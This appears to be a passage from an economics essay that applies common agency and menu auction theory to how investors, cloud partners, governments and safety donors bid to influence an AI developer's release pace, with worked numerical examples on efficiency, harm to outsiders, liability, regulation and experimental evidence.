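The second theorem is that the agent chooses an action with the largest joint surplus in every truthful equilibrium, and that at least one such equilibrium always exists. The efficiency part has a short proof, which is easiest to follow by supposing the claim is false.

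Suppose all four principals made truthful offers and the developer chose Measured. Fast is worth 4 more than Measured to the investor and 2 more to the cloud partner, so their offers for Fast must be higher by at least 4 and 2. Fast is worth 1 less than Measured to the government and 3 less to the donor, so their offers for Fast can be lower by at most 1 and 3. The offers for Fast must therefore total at least 4 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 2 more than the offers for Measured. The developer would earn more from Fast, so it would not have chosen Measured.

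The general proof has the same steps. If the developer has chosen s, a truthful offer for any other action t satisfies

fᵢ(t) ≥ fᵢ(s) + gᵢ(t) − gᵢ(s).

The sign is "at least" because the floor of zero can only push an offer up. Adding this over all the principals, and writing G for the sum of their gross payoffs, gives

F(t) − F(s) ≥ G(t) − G(s).

Subtracting the developer's costs from both sides shows that the developer gains at least as much from switching to t as joint surplus rises. It would therefore switch away from any action that wasn't efficient for the parties. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) explains that truthful offers make the decision-maker the residual claimant, who receives whatever is left over. Because each backer's offer puts a price on its own interests, the developer takes all of those interests into account, even if it doesn't care about them.

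Bernheim and Whinston conclude from the same result that competing companies can hire a common agent, set their terms separately, and still end up with the marketing plan a cartel would have chosen. A competition authority would find no agreement between them. In the example, too, the four principals never coordinate, yet the developer does what they would have chosen if they had pooled their interests.

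Bernheim and Whinston's model assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Dixit and colleagues later dropped that assumption and still found that truthful equilibria are efficient, although the agent's action can then depend on how the players divide the gains. Ko's *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* added limits on what each principal can spend.

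In Boultzis's model, one principal's payment can affect another principal directly. This matters for AI developers because an investor who owns part of the company may benefit whenever someone else gives the company money. Such spillovers can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each principal acts sensibly but all end up worse off. Boultzis shows that the outcome is still efficient under certain conditions. One is that no change in payments for the same action could make the agent and all the principals better off at once.

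The principals must also be able to see what they are paying for. Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026) write in *BROCADE* that Bernheim and Whinston "largely settled" the case of one agent whose actions everyone can observe, but that the problem is still largely open when actions are hidden and information is incomplete. A release date is easy to observe, so it fits the basic model much better than the quality of pre-release testing does.

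### What the donor's offer changes

If the donor leaves and the other three make new offers, the joint surplus becomes 2 for Slow, 15 for Measured and 20 for Fast, so the developer still picks Fast. But the only rival offer is now the government's 1 for Measured. The investor and the cloud partner need to pay only 1 between them to match it, so the developer earns 1 instead of 5.

The donor's offer therefore brings the developer another 4 billion without changing its plan. The principals who wanted speed pay the extra money, because they have to pay 5 billion for Fast once someone is willing to pay 5 billion for Slow. The donor pays nothing, because it offered nothing for Fast, but it doesn't get the slower plan it wanted.

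The developer earns only 1 if the other principals know from the start that the donor is absent. If the donor withdrew after the others had committed to paying 5, the developer would still collect 5. Both results are consistent with Dixit and colleagues' rule that the agent earns the same if any one principal offers nothing, because that rule holds the other principals' menus fixed.

Bernheim and Whinston give a general way to calculate such figures. In a truthful equilibrium, no group of principals can keep more between them than the group adds to the joint surplus. In symbols, if J is the group, s the chosen action and G₋J the total gross payoff of everyone outside the group, then the members of J together keep at most

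[G(s) − d(s)] − the largest value of [G₋J(t) − d(t)] over all actions t.

The others can reach 20 without the donor, so it adds nothing and keeps nothing. The investor, the cloud partner and the government together add 15, because the developer and the donor could produce only 5 on their own, by choosing Slow. If those three kept 16, they would leave only 4 for the developer and the donor, who could do better without them. So the three can keep at most 15, and the developer gets at least 5. Game theorists say that a division no group could improve on by itself is in the core, and Feng traces a line of research that has used this connection between menu auctions and the core since 1986.

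The principals in a truthful equilibrium keep as much as these limits allow. The developer's income here is therefore 5 in every truthful equilibrium, but the principals can divide that payment in different ways. The investor might pay anything from 2 to 5, the cloud partner from 0 to 3 and the government from 0 to 1. According to *Dynamic common agency* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2003), the payoffs are unique only when each principal keeps exactly what it adds to the total. The two professors who shared a secretary met this condition, because Adams added 20 to the joint surplus and kept 20, and Baker added 10 and kept 10. Here the investor adds 8, the cloud partner 6 and the government 4, for a total of 18, but together they can keep only 15.

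The donor currently values Measured over Fast by 3. The other three lose a total of 5 if the developer moves from Fast to Measured, so the donor would have to value Measured over Fast by more than 5 to change the plan. To get Slow, it would have to value Slow over Fast by more than 18.

If the donor cared twice as much about every plan, its figures would be 10, 6 and 0. The joint surplus would then be 12 for Slow, 21 for Measured and 20 for Fast, and the developer would choose Measured. The donor would have to pay at least 5, the amount the others would lose from the change, so it would gain at most 1 overall. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in 2017 was $30 million. If these invented figures are roughly the right scale, a donor of that size could not change the plan by bidding alone.

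Which plan the donor cares about also matters. Suppose the donor valued Slow at 9 instead of 5, with its other figures unchanged. The developer would still pick Fast, and the developer's income would rise from 5 to 9. Bernheim and Whinston note more generally that a principal who wants his favourite action more does not usually gain bargaining power and "only hurts his opponents". A donor has a better chance with a compromise that the other principals dislike least.

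### Talks among the principals

The investor and the cloud partner would like to avoid paying the extra 4. Bernheim and Whinston ask what happens if the principals can talk before making their offers but cannot make binding agreements. They call an equilibrium coalition-proof if, whenever a group of principals could gain by changing their offers together, some smaller group within it would then want to break that agreement.

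If the four principals agreed that the donor would stay silent and the others would pay only 1 for Fast, the donor would have a reason to break the agreement. Slow is worth 5 to the donor, so it could offer slightly more than 1, get Slow, and gain almost 4. The others would expect this and go back to paying 5. A pact between only the investor and the cloud partner would also fail, because if they paid less than 5 in total, the developer would take the donor's offer.

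The third theorem is that every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, and that every coalition-proof equilibrium has an efficient action and the same payoffs as some truthful one. The offers may differ, but only in ways that don't affect the result. Part of the reason is that an inefficient action wastes surplus, so for any stable arrangement built on one, there is a truthful equilibrium that the principals would prefer, and they can move to it by talking to each other.

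For AI, this is probably a better reason to take truthful equilibria seriously than their simplicity, because a developer's large backers talk to one another and some negotiate in the same funding rounds. It is less clear that a safety donor or a government would be part of those conversations.

These talks are about offers to the developer, and the principals cannot pay one another. If a binding contract let the investor, the cloud partner and the government pay the donor to stay out, they would save 4 between them and could share some of it with the donor. The developer would still choose Fast but would receive 4 less.

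The same thing would happen without any contract if the investor and the donor were one party, and some safety donors do hold shares in a developer. A single principal with both sets of interests would value the three plans at 5, 9 and 10. Its concern for safety would only weaken its preference for Fast, which it would still choose by a small margin. It would have no reason to bid against itself for Slow, so the developer would earn 1, as it did when the donor was absent.

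### Why disagreement pays the developer

The table shows how the developer's income changes as more principals join the example.

| Principals making offers | Developer's choice | Developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Investor and cloud partner | Fast | 0 |
| Investor, cloud partner and government | Fast | 1 |
| All four | Fast | 5 |
| All four, with the donor caring twice as much | Measured | 9 to 10 |

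The investor and the cloud partner both want Fast, so neither has to pay the developer anything beyond its costs, which are zero here. Each principal who wants something else gives the developer a better alternative, and the others have to match it. For two principals and an agent with no preferences of its own, Bernheim and Whinston's formula for the agent's income is

what A's favourite action is worth to A + what B's favourite action is worth to B − the largest joint surplus.

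The developer's income is zero if A and B have the same favourite. It grows as either of them more strongly prefers its own favourite to the action that is best for both together. The developer gains from this disagreement without doing anything to encourage it. Laussel and Le Breton (2001) study this income in detail in *Conflict and cooperation*. They assume that everyone is fully informed, so competition among the principals is its only possible source.

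The agent gets the full value when the principals are only dividing something up. If two cloud companies would each pay up to 8 billion for all of a developer's computing business, and proportionately less for part of it, the formula gives the developer all 8 billion (8 + 8 − 8 = 8). Such rivalry can make a developer rich without giving it any reason to be faster or more careful.

Dixit and colleagues find the same pattern in politics. In their model, lobbies offer contributions to a government that can give money to anyone. A single lobby keeps all the gains from its relationship with the government. When there are two or more, the government captures all the gains, because it can cut off any lobby that stops contributing and give the money to another, whose truthful offer returns every dollar it receives. Each lobby is no better off than if it had stayed out while the others lobbied. They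 would all gain if they agreed to stop, but each would want to start lobbying if none of the others did.

Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026) point out in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* that the principals compete in this way because one action applies to all of them. In their model, the agent can instead take a separate action for each principal, and the principals share their results and design their payments together. If there are enough identical principals, they can keep almost all the surplus. A developer can give its customers different prices and products, but it can't release the same model early for an investor and late for a donor, so its principals all face the same release date.

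In the model, the developer's income has no further consequences. A real developer could spend the extra 4 billion on chips, and the donor's losing offer would then have helped to pay for faster work later. The offer might also slow later work, since the investor and the cloud partner would have 4 billion less to put into the next AI model.

Lefebvre and Martimort object that this account is too smooth to describe politics well. If the outcome is always efficient for those who make offers, the theory can't explain why some interest groups are active and others never appear, or why groups would merge for any reason other than to pay the decision-maker less. It also separates the choice of policy from who gains, though the two are usually hard to disentangle.

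In the basic model, making an offer is free, so a safety donor who is bound to lose might as well make one. If drafting and negotiating the offer cost even a little, a safety donor who expected to lose would stay out of the bidding. The developer would still choose Fast, but it would earn 1 instead of 5.

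## People without an offer and principals who can pay cheaply

In the example with four principals, the developer chose Fast, the plan with the largest joint surplus. Suppose the release also harms people who made the developer no offer, such as the victims of cyberattacks that the new model makes easier. The table adds invented figures for this harm, in billions of dollars.

| | Slow | Measured | Fast |
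|---|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus of the four principals | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total for everyone | 7 | 17 | 14 |

Measured is now the best plan for everyone taken together, but the developer still picks Fast and earns 5 because the harm doesn't change anyone's offer.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the costs of cyberattacks, one of its cases, fall mainly on victims and institutions, and that companies don't fully count these costs when they decide what to release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

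The risk of a disaster that would also hurt the principals might not change their offers either. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), ruin harms the leader and the follower equally, so it doesn't affect a player's decision about whether to go first. An investor who thinks a rival will release a dangerous model anyway has no reason to pay its own developer to wait.

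The choice of plan depends on who bears the harm. If the same losses of 0, 1 and 6 fell on the investor, it would value the three plans at 0, 5 and 4, and the developer would choose Measured. In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, Grossman and Helpman (2000) find a similar pattern in trade politics, where a free trade agreement has the best political prospects when it might harm society. An agreement that only diverts purchases from cheap outside producers to a partner country pleases exporters and hurts no domestic industry, so few organised groups oppose it. An agreement that creates new trade takes income from domestic firms, so those firms oppose it.

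If the government counts the outsiders' harm as its own loss, it values the plans at 2, 4 and −2. The joint surplus becomes 7, 17 and 14, and the developer chooses Measured. Moving from Fast to Measured leaves the four principals worse off by 2 in total but reduces the outsiders' harm by 5, so the developer chooses Measured as long as the government counts more than two-fifths of the harm. This would also happen if the government cared only about its own citizens and more than two-fifths of the harm fell on them.

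But the government has to pay for this. The investor and the cloud partner lose 6 by giving up Fast, so the government and the donor must together pay 6 for Measured, and at least 3 of that must come from the government. The developer earns 6, which is more than it earned for Fast, and taxpayers have in effect paid it not to harm the public. If the government could instead fine the developer more than 6 for choosing Fast, it would not have to pay for Measured.

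### Organised and unorganised groups

The best-known model of people without an offer is about tariffs. In Grossman and Helpman (1994), *Protection for Sale*, some industries have a lobby that offers the government contributions depending on its trade policy, and others have no lobby. The government wants contributions but also cares about voters' welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also called *Protection for Sale*, write its objective as

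βW + (1 − β)C,

where W is the welfare of the whole population, C is total contributions and β is a number between 0 and 1.

When lobbies make truthful offers, their contributions rise by a dollar whenever their members gain a dollar. A dollar of benefit to someone in a lobby therefore counts as β + (1 − β) = 1 in the government's decision, while a dollar of benefit to anyone else counts as β. A developer with the same objective would score Measured at 18 − β and Fast at 20 − 6β, so it would choose Measured if β were above 0.4.

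People without a lobby can do worse than if the government simply ignored them. The model's formula for the tariff rate t on an industry's goods is

t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α)] × (z / e).

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby, z is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price. If α and β are both one half, the part in square brackets is 1/3 for an organised industry and −1/3 for an unorganised one. The unorganised industry therefore gets a negative tariff, which is a subsidy for the imports that compete with it. Members of other lobbies want cheap imports as consumers, so their offers push the government to subsidise those imports.

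Goldberg and Maggi point out two cases in which the government chooses free trade, the best policy for society in this model. One is β = 1, when the government doesn't care about contributions. The other is when every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, because the lobbies' joint surplus then equals society's welfare.

The second case cannot apply to an AI developer, since the possible victims of an accident are too numerous and scattered to bid as a group. Their interests therefore count only through β. Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of β for American trade policy was surprisingly high, but elections keep β up for governments. In a later model, Grossman and Helpman find that parties give more weight to welfare when more voters know the issues. A company has no voters, so its β depends on the people who run it and on what the law makes them care about.

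Dixit and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker gives any positive weight to everyone's welfare, its choice is Pareto-efficient for the whole population, with the lobbies' payments held fixed: no other choice would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This guarantees outsiders very little. A developer with β = 0.1 would score Fast at 19.4 and Measured at 17.9, and so would choose Fast. Fast is Pareto-efficient because the investor would lose from a switch to Measured, even though outsiders would gain more than the principals lost. A government can sometimes tax the winners to compensate the losers, but a developer cannot.

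### Payments that cost less than they are worth

So far, a dollar spent by any principal has been worth a dollar to the developer. Bernheim and Whinston also consider a principal who can do the decision-maker a great favour at little cost. If aᵢ is what the agent gains for each dollar that principal i spends, then in a truthful equilibrium the agent chooses the action with the largest value of

a₁g₁(s) + a₂g₂(s) + … + aₙgₙ(s).

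Each principal's gross payoff now counts in proportion to how cheaply it can pay. (An agent with its own costs would subtract them from this sum.)

Cloud companies can often pay in computing credits instead of cash. Suppose the credits cost the cloud partner a third of what they are worth to the developer, so a = 3, while everyone else pays in cash. The government still counts the harm to outsiders.

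| | Measured | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Investor (a = 1) | 6 | 10 |
| Cloud partner (a = 3) | 12 | 18 |
| Government, counting the harm (a = 1) | 4 | −2 |
| Donor (a = 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 25 | 26 |

The developer goes back to Fast. The cloud partner gains only 2 more from Fast than from Measured, but it can spend that 2 on credits worth 6 to the developer. The investor's 4 brings the total for Fast to 10, while the government and the donor would pay at most 9 for Measured. The developer switches to Fast once a exceeds 2.5. The credits create some value, because the developer gains more than the partner gives up, but the partner could provide the same credits under Measured.

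No disclosed contract shows the value of a for a real supplier. It is probably high when the supplier has idle chips and the developer would otherwise have to rent capacity at short notice, which Anthropic has found expensive. When chips are scarce, a supplier that gives credits to one developer gives up a sale to another customer, so a falls towards 1.

Governments may be able to offer a developer something valuable while giving up even less. Delaware gave up little by consenting to OpenAI's restructuring, but billions of dollars in funding depended on its consent. If the government in the example could offer permissions worth twice as much to the developer as the government gave up by granting them, the weighted totals would be 29 for Measured and 24 for Fast. A government with something the developer badly needs can therefore outweigh a supplier with cheap credits.

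The developer's need for money also affects its choice. Dixit and colleagues show that the agent's own feelings about an action are divided by how much it values a dollar before they are added to the sum. Suppose no principal counts the harm and everyone pays in cash, but the developer would give up 50 cents to spare outsiders a dollar of harm. It scores Measured at 17.5 and Fast at 17, so it chooses Measured. If it then runs short of cash and each dollar becomes twice as valuable to it, it cares about outsiders as much as before but would give up only 25 cents to spare them a dollar of harm. The scores become 17.75 for Measured and 18.5 for Fast, so it chooses Fast.

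In Dixit and colleagues' general model, an extra dollar can be worth less to someone who already has many, so large payments can leave the agent rich enough to follow its own preferences.

In Dixit and colleagues' model, the government takes the whole gain from competing lobbies only because it can move money between groups without waste. If it can reward supporters only through wasteful policies, such as tariffs that distort prices, replacing a lobby that stops contributing becomes expensive, and the lobby can keep an amount equal to that expense. Dixit and colleagues suggest that lobbies might therefore prefer a constitution that allows only such policies. By the same reasoning, a chip supplier can keep more of its gain if the developer would have to rewrite its software to use a competitor's chips.

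When the government does take everything, part of that comes from taxing people who have no lobby. So competition among the principals changes who profits at these people's expense, but doesn't protect them.

### Principals with limited budgets

Ko gives an example with two bidders who can each spend at most 2. One values the first action at 6 and the second at 1, and the other values them the opposite way round. Each offers 2 for its favourite, which leaves the agent indifferent, and neither can offer more to break the tie, so either action can be the equilibrium. If the first bidder valued its favourite at 60 instead of 6, its spending limit would prevent it from raising its offer to reflect that, and the agent could still choose the second action even though it was worth far less in total.

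Suppose that, in the four-principal example, the government counts the harm but can spend only 2, and the donor can spend only 1. Everyone again pays in cash. The government and the donor would need to pay 6 between them to get Measured, but they have only 3, so the investor and the cloud partner can keep Fast by paying 3 between them. The developer chooses Fast even though Measured has the larger joint surplus, 17 against 14. Bernheim and Whinston's guarantee fails here because it assumes that principals can spend as much as an action is worth to them.

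Limits on offers can help outsiders when they bind the other side. Ko mentions American restrictions on political contributions as an example. If a rule capped the investor's and the cloud partner's offers at 2 each, they could offer at most 4 in total for Fast, and a government and donor with enough money could get Measured chosen for slightly more than 4 instead of 6.

### Who could stand in for the outsiders

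The developer chooses the same plan whichever principal counts the harm to outsiders, so a donor could represent them as well as a government could. The donor would value the plans at 5, 2 and −6, and the developer would choose Measured. But the donor would again have to pay at least 5 billion, and few donors have that much to spend on one company's release date. A government can raise more and can also threaten fines, but the government in the example wants a capable model soon, so it protects outsiders only if it counts enough of the harm to them.

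Liability law makes the developer pay for the harm. If courts made it pay for all of the harm, its costs would be 0, 1 and 6, and it would choose Measured. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists reasons why liability often falls short of this, including that some companies can't afford the damages and some expect a government bailout.

Suppose the harm of 6 under Fast is a 1 in 100 chance of $600 billion in damage, and Measured reduces the chance to 1 in 600. A developer with $200 billion to lose would expect to pay $2 billion under Fast and about $0.33 billion under Measured. The totals would be $18 billion and about $17.7 billion, so it would choose Fast. Liability would lead it to choose Measured only if it had more than $240 billion to lose.

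Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own together. If riskier release plans carried higher premiums, the insurer would in effect charge the developer on behalf of outsiders. A flat premium would make Fast more attractive, because the developer would pay the same as for Measured and the insurer would cover the damage.

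Liability for an existential disaster is useless because nobody would be left to collect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore proposes that a developer put up capital in advance and lose it if it deploys artificial general intelligence without independent safety certification. In its formula, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile rises with

launch cost + (chance that the system is unsafe) × (capital at stake).

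With a 10% chance of failure, putting $10 billion at stake deters a launch as much as adding $1 billion to its cost. The formula probably understates the effect, because under the proposed rule an uncertified developer would lose the capital even if nothing went wrong.

The developer in the example would choose Measured if choosing Fast meant losing slightly more than 2 billion. That loss is less than the fine of 6 billion because the government and the donor already prefer Measured by a total of 4 billion, even if neither counts the harm to outsiders. The fines in New York's RAISE Act are far smaller.

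Regulators can also set a minimum level of safety, but a weak minimum can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for customers. The developer chooses the model's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. The two companies share the revenue that safety earns, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

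In the simplest version of their model, with equal shares, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose the regulator then sets a minimum of 0.49 that applies only to the specialist. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must then reach 0.49 by itself and still makes a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost zero, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter.

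Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums for both companies can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies would have liked this arrangement without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models several competing specialists and finds that a minimum on either level of the supply chain raises investment in safety instead of backfiring. The developer chooses its safety spending before it negotiates fees, so neglecting safety probably lowers the fees it can charge. Very strict rules can still reduce profits enough to drive the developer out of the market. The paper covers everyday errors such as bad advice but not catastrophes. In Laufer and colleagues' model, safety matters to the companies only through its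 effect on revenue, so we can't tell from either model how a minimum would affect harm that customers never notice.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on the developer itself, which avoids the mistake of regulating only the specialist, but none of them sets a minimum level of safety.

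## When principals settle on an action none of them wanted most

Truthful offers lead the developer to the plan with the largest joint surplus, but principals don't have to make them. An investor might promise money only for speed, and a donor only for a pause. If both do this, the developer may choose a plan that leaves each worse off than a compromise would.

*Games Played through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2001) has an example with two principals and four actions, which builds on one by Bernheim and Whinston. The table keeps the example's figures but adds labels for an AI developer and treats the amounts as billions of dollars. "Neither" means that the developer does other work, which is slightly useful to both principals. The developer has no preference among the actions.

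| | Race | Measured pace | Pause | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the investor | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Worth to the donor | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Joint surplus | 8 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose the investor offers 7 for racing, the donor offers 7 for a pause, and neither offers anything for the measured pace. The developer races. The investor keeps 1 and the donor gets nothing, yet neither can do better by changing its own menu. To get the measured pace, the investor would have to match the donor's 7 by itself, but the measured pace is worth only 6 to it. The donor would likewise have to match the investor's 7 by itself, and outbidding the investor for a pause would cost the donor more than the pause is worth to it.

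The same game has a much better equilibrium, in which both principals also offer something for the compromise.

| | Race | Measured pace | Pause | Neither | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer races** | | | | | |
| Investor offers | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Donor offers | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Developer takes the measured pace** | | | | | |
| Investor offers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
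| Donor offers | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Each principal is 4 better off under the second set of offers. Half of their combined gain of 8 comes from the larger joint surplus. The other half comes from the developer, which earns 3 instead of 7.

Before payment, the investor prefers racing to every other action, but it has to pay 7 for racing and would rather have the measured pace for 1.

In a slightly different game in *Sequential Common Agency* (Prat and Rustichini, 1998), the fourth action is worth 5 to each principal instead of 1, and the principals can settle on it although it is nobody's favourite even before payments are counted. In one equilibrium, each principal offers 6 for its own favourite and 3 for the fourth action. The agent chooses the fourth action, although both principals would prefer the compromise, which is worth 6 to each. Prat and Rustichini find this equilibrium artificial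 because the fourth action and the compromise are so similar. They are less willing to dismiss the equilibrium in which each principal bids only for its favourite.

### Why the compromise gets no offers

In equilibrium, no principal would gain by paying for a different action. If there are n principals and the developer has no costs, adding up this condition over all of them gives

G(t) − G(s) ≤ (n − 1) × [F(s) − F(t)],

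where s is the chosen action, t is any other action, G is the principals' total gross payoff and F is their total offer. The left side is the surplus wasted by choosing s instead of t. In the example it is 12 − 8 = 4, and the right side is 7 − 0 = 7, so the race can survive as an equilibrium. The more the principals bid for the extremes and the less they bid for the compromise, the more surplus they can waste.

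This kind of failure can't happen when the developer has only two actions and doesn't care which it takes. In equilibrium it then receives equal offers for both, so the right side of the formula is zero. Without the option to pause, the developer would choose the measured pace over racing. The donor would have to pay at least 2, because the investor gains 2 from racing instead. The donor could keep as much as 4. The option to pause can therefore hurt the donor by drawing its money away from the measured pace.

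A failure can occur with only two actions if the developer has costs of its own. In another of Prat and Rustichini's examples, an action is worth 2 to each of two principals and costs the agent 3. Suppose the action is a safety test and the principals are two large customers. The test is worth doing because its total value is 4, and each customer could pay 1.5. But if neither offers anything, neither has a reason to start, because it would have to pay the full 3 for a test worth 2 to it.

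### Paying for one action only

In *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999) call an equilibrium natural if each principal offers money for at most one action. They prove that every common agency game has a natural equilibrium, and that it is much easier to compute than a truthful one. An investor making a truthful offer has to value every plan the developer might consider, while an investor making a natural offer only has to pick one plan and name a price.

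In the example, every natural equilibrium ends in a race. A principal would pay for the measured pace only to beat the other principal's bid for something else. But the same money would buy its own favourite, so it would switch. Both principals therefore bid for their favourites, and the investor wins because racing is worth 8 to it and a pause is worth only 7 to the donor.

Natural offers can lead to a bad choice when the efficient plan is a compromise. In the earlier example with four principals, though, the efficient plan was Fast, which was also the favourite of the two who paid for it. If the donor had offered only its 5 for Slow, without the 3 for Measured, all four menus would have been natural and the developer would still have chosen Fast.

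When the donor cared twice as much, valuing Slow at 10 and Measured at 6, truthful offers led to Measured. Suppose the donor instead bids 10 for Slow and nothing for Measured. The investor and the cloud partner can then secure Fast by paying 6 and 4, and the government, which gets 4 from Fast without paying, has no reason to interfere. These offers are also an equilibrium. The donor loses Measured, a compromise it could have won, because it bid only for Slow.

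### What people do in experiments

Kirchsteiger and Prat ran a laboratory experiment using a common agency game in which the truthful equilibrium and the natural equilibrium predict different actions. The agent chose the natural equilibrium's action in 65% of the matches and the truthful equilibrium's action in less than 5%. The remaining matches, about 30%, fitted neither prediction.

This result is a serious problem for the view that competing offers produce an efficient choice. A principal loses nothing by making truthful offers, but participants in this game mostly didn't make them. Still, this is only one game, and Kirchsteiger and Prat chose it because the two predictions differ there. A cloud company with a team of analysts can also calculate more than a laboratory volunteer.

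A later experiment looks more favourable. In *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020) had people play the principals while computers played several agents. The theory predicts an efficient outcome in these games, and it predicted the agents' actions remarkably well, but the principals' offers differed systematically from the equilibrium amounts. In an earlier version of the paper, Ensthaler and colleagues (2016) reported that offers in some treatments were too low. They explain the pattern with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more.

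The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. The theory's prediction of efficiency is strongest when each agent has only two actions, which leaves no compromise between extremes for principals to neglect. Han and Leal (2024), in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, ran a related experiment with two principals and two agents, each with two actions. The principals could make their payments depend on what the agents reported about the other principal's offer. Efficient outcomes were the most common, whether computers or people played the agents. The typical principal's offer for an agent's less attractive action also fell quickly to zero. Paying for only one action does no harm when there are just two, but in Kirchsteiger and Prat's game it led principals away from the efficient choice.

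*Horizontal and Vertical Conflict* (Galiani, Long and colleagues, 2016) tested a different part of the theory, the claim that disagreement among principals raises the agent's income. The game had two principals and one agent, who chose how much to tax everyone for a public good. In the first treatment, all players started with equal wealth. In the second, one principal was richer than the other, and in the third the gap was wider, so the two wanted increasingly different policies. The agent's income rose at each step, though by less than the model predicted. The shortfall was smaller among players who had scored well on a quiz about the rules, but it didn't disappear. The agent's income rises with conflict in both truthful and natural equilibria, so this result doesn't favour either.

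The experiments support the prediction that backers who disagree will pay an AI developer more. They give much less reason to expect those backers to compromise when the developer has several possible plans.

### Donors who fund only pauses

A donor like the one in the table can avoid the race by adding a second entry to its menu. Suppose it keeps its offer of 7 for a pause and also offers slightly more than 2 for the measured pace. If the investor doesn't respond, the developer still races and the donor still pays nothing. But the investor can now get the measured pace by adding slightly less than 5, which would leave it with slightly more than the 1 it keeps from racing. The donor would then keep almost 4.

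The investor can also make the first move. If it offers slightly more than 1 for the measured pace, the donor gains by paying the rest, and the investor keeps almost 5. An investor who funds only speed therefore loses money by it, even if it cares nothing for safety, because it spends 7 to outbid a donor who would have settled for less.

With more principals, one extra entry may not be enough. In the four-principal example, suppose the donor who bid 10 for Slow now adds 6 for Measured. The developer would need another 4 to make Measured as attractive as Fast. The investor, the cloud partner and the government would all gain by splitting that 4 in the right way, but none would gain by paying it alone, so they would have to talk to each other first.

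This advice doesn't help a donor who thinks the measured pace is nearly as dangerous as the race. Such a donor values the compromise at close to zero, so bidding for it would waste money. The advice applies to donors who would much prefer a measured pace to a race but spend all their money and effort asking for a pause. It also matters only if the donor has enough money to force the investor to respond.

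No contract that OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed rewards this kind of compromise. An investor could add a term that does at little cost, for example by extending a revenue deadline when an outside evaluator asks for more time.

### When one principal's money affects another

In the example, the donor cares which plan the developer chooses but not how much the investor pays for it. That may be unrealistic. Boultzis gives the case of states in a federation that lobby the central government for money and also pay for public safety, which benefits their neighbours. Money a state spends on lobbying can't go to public safety, so its neighbours lose even if the government ignores the lobbying. Similarly, a foundation that pays a developer to delay a release has less left to fund safety research that other foundations value.

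An investor's payment can hurt a donor more directly if the developer spends it on chips for the next model. Suppose each dollar the investor pays for racing costs the donor 20 cents. If the investor offers 8 for racing, the full value it places on racing, the donor would lose 1.6 from a race. The donor would rather pay 8 for a pause worth 7 to it and lose only 1. These offers are an equilibrium in which the developer pauses and collects 8. The donor pays more than the pause is worth to keep the developer from receiving the investor's money. Both principals would still do better with the measured pace, and the offers that lead to it are still an equilibrium.

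Payments can also help other principals. For example, an investor who owns 30% of a developer gains roughly 30 cents from each dollar that someone else gives the company. Shared ownership doesn't by itself violate Boultzis's condition that a change in payments alone can't benefit everyone, because the owners' shares total at most 100%, so together they can't get back more than they put in. The condition could fail if the money paid for something that every backer used, such as better protection against model theft, and if that protection was worth more to them in total than it cost.

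### Offers made in turn

The principals in these examples bid at the same time. In *Sequential Common Agency*, Prat and Rustichini have the principals make public offers one after another, and then the agent chooses. They had in mind hearings in the US Congress, where lobbyists state their positions publicly and in turn, and so signal whom they will reward. If one action has the largest joint surplus, the agent chooses it in every equilibrium of this game, whatever the order of the offers.

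Suppose the investor goes first, knowing that the donor will see its menu and then pay for whichever action suits the donor best. The donor values a pause at 7 and the measured pace at 6, so the investor offers 1 for the measured pace and nothing for anything else. The donor is left with 6 whether it pays 1 to get a pause or accepts the measured pace for nothing. If the investor offered slightly more, the donor would prefer the measured pace. The more the donor likes an action, the less the investor has to add to make it acceptable, so the investor takes the donor's interests into account to save money.

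If the donor goes first, it has to offer 2 for the measured pace, because racing is worth 2 more to the investor. Prat and Rustichini call these equilibria thrifty, since each principal offers money only for the action the agent will choose.

| How the principals bid | Developer's choice | Investor keeps | Donor keeps | Developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, each for its favourite only | Race | 1 | 0 | 7 |
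| Together, truthfully | Measured pace | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Investor first | Measured pace | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Donor first | Measured pace | 6 | 4 | 2 |

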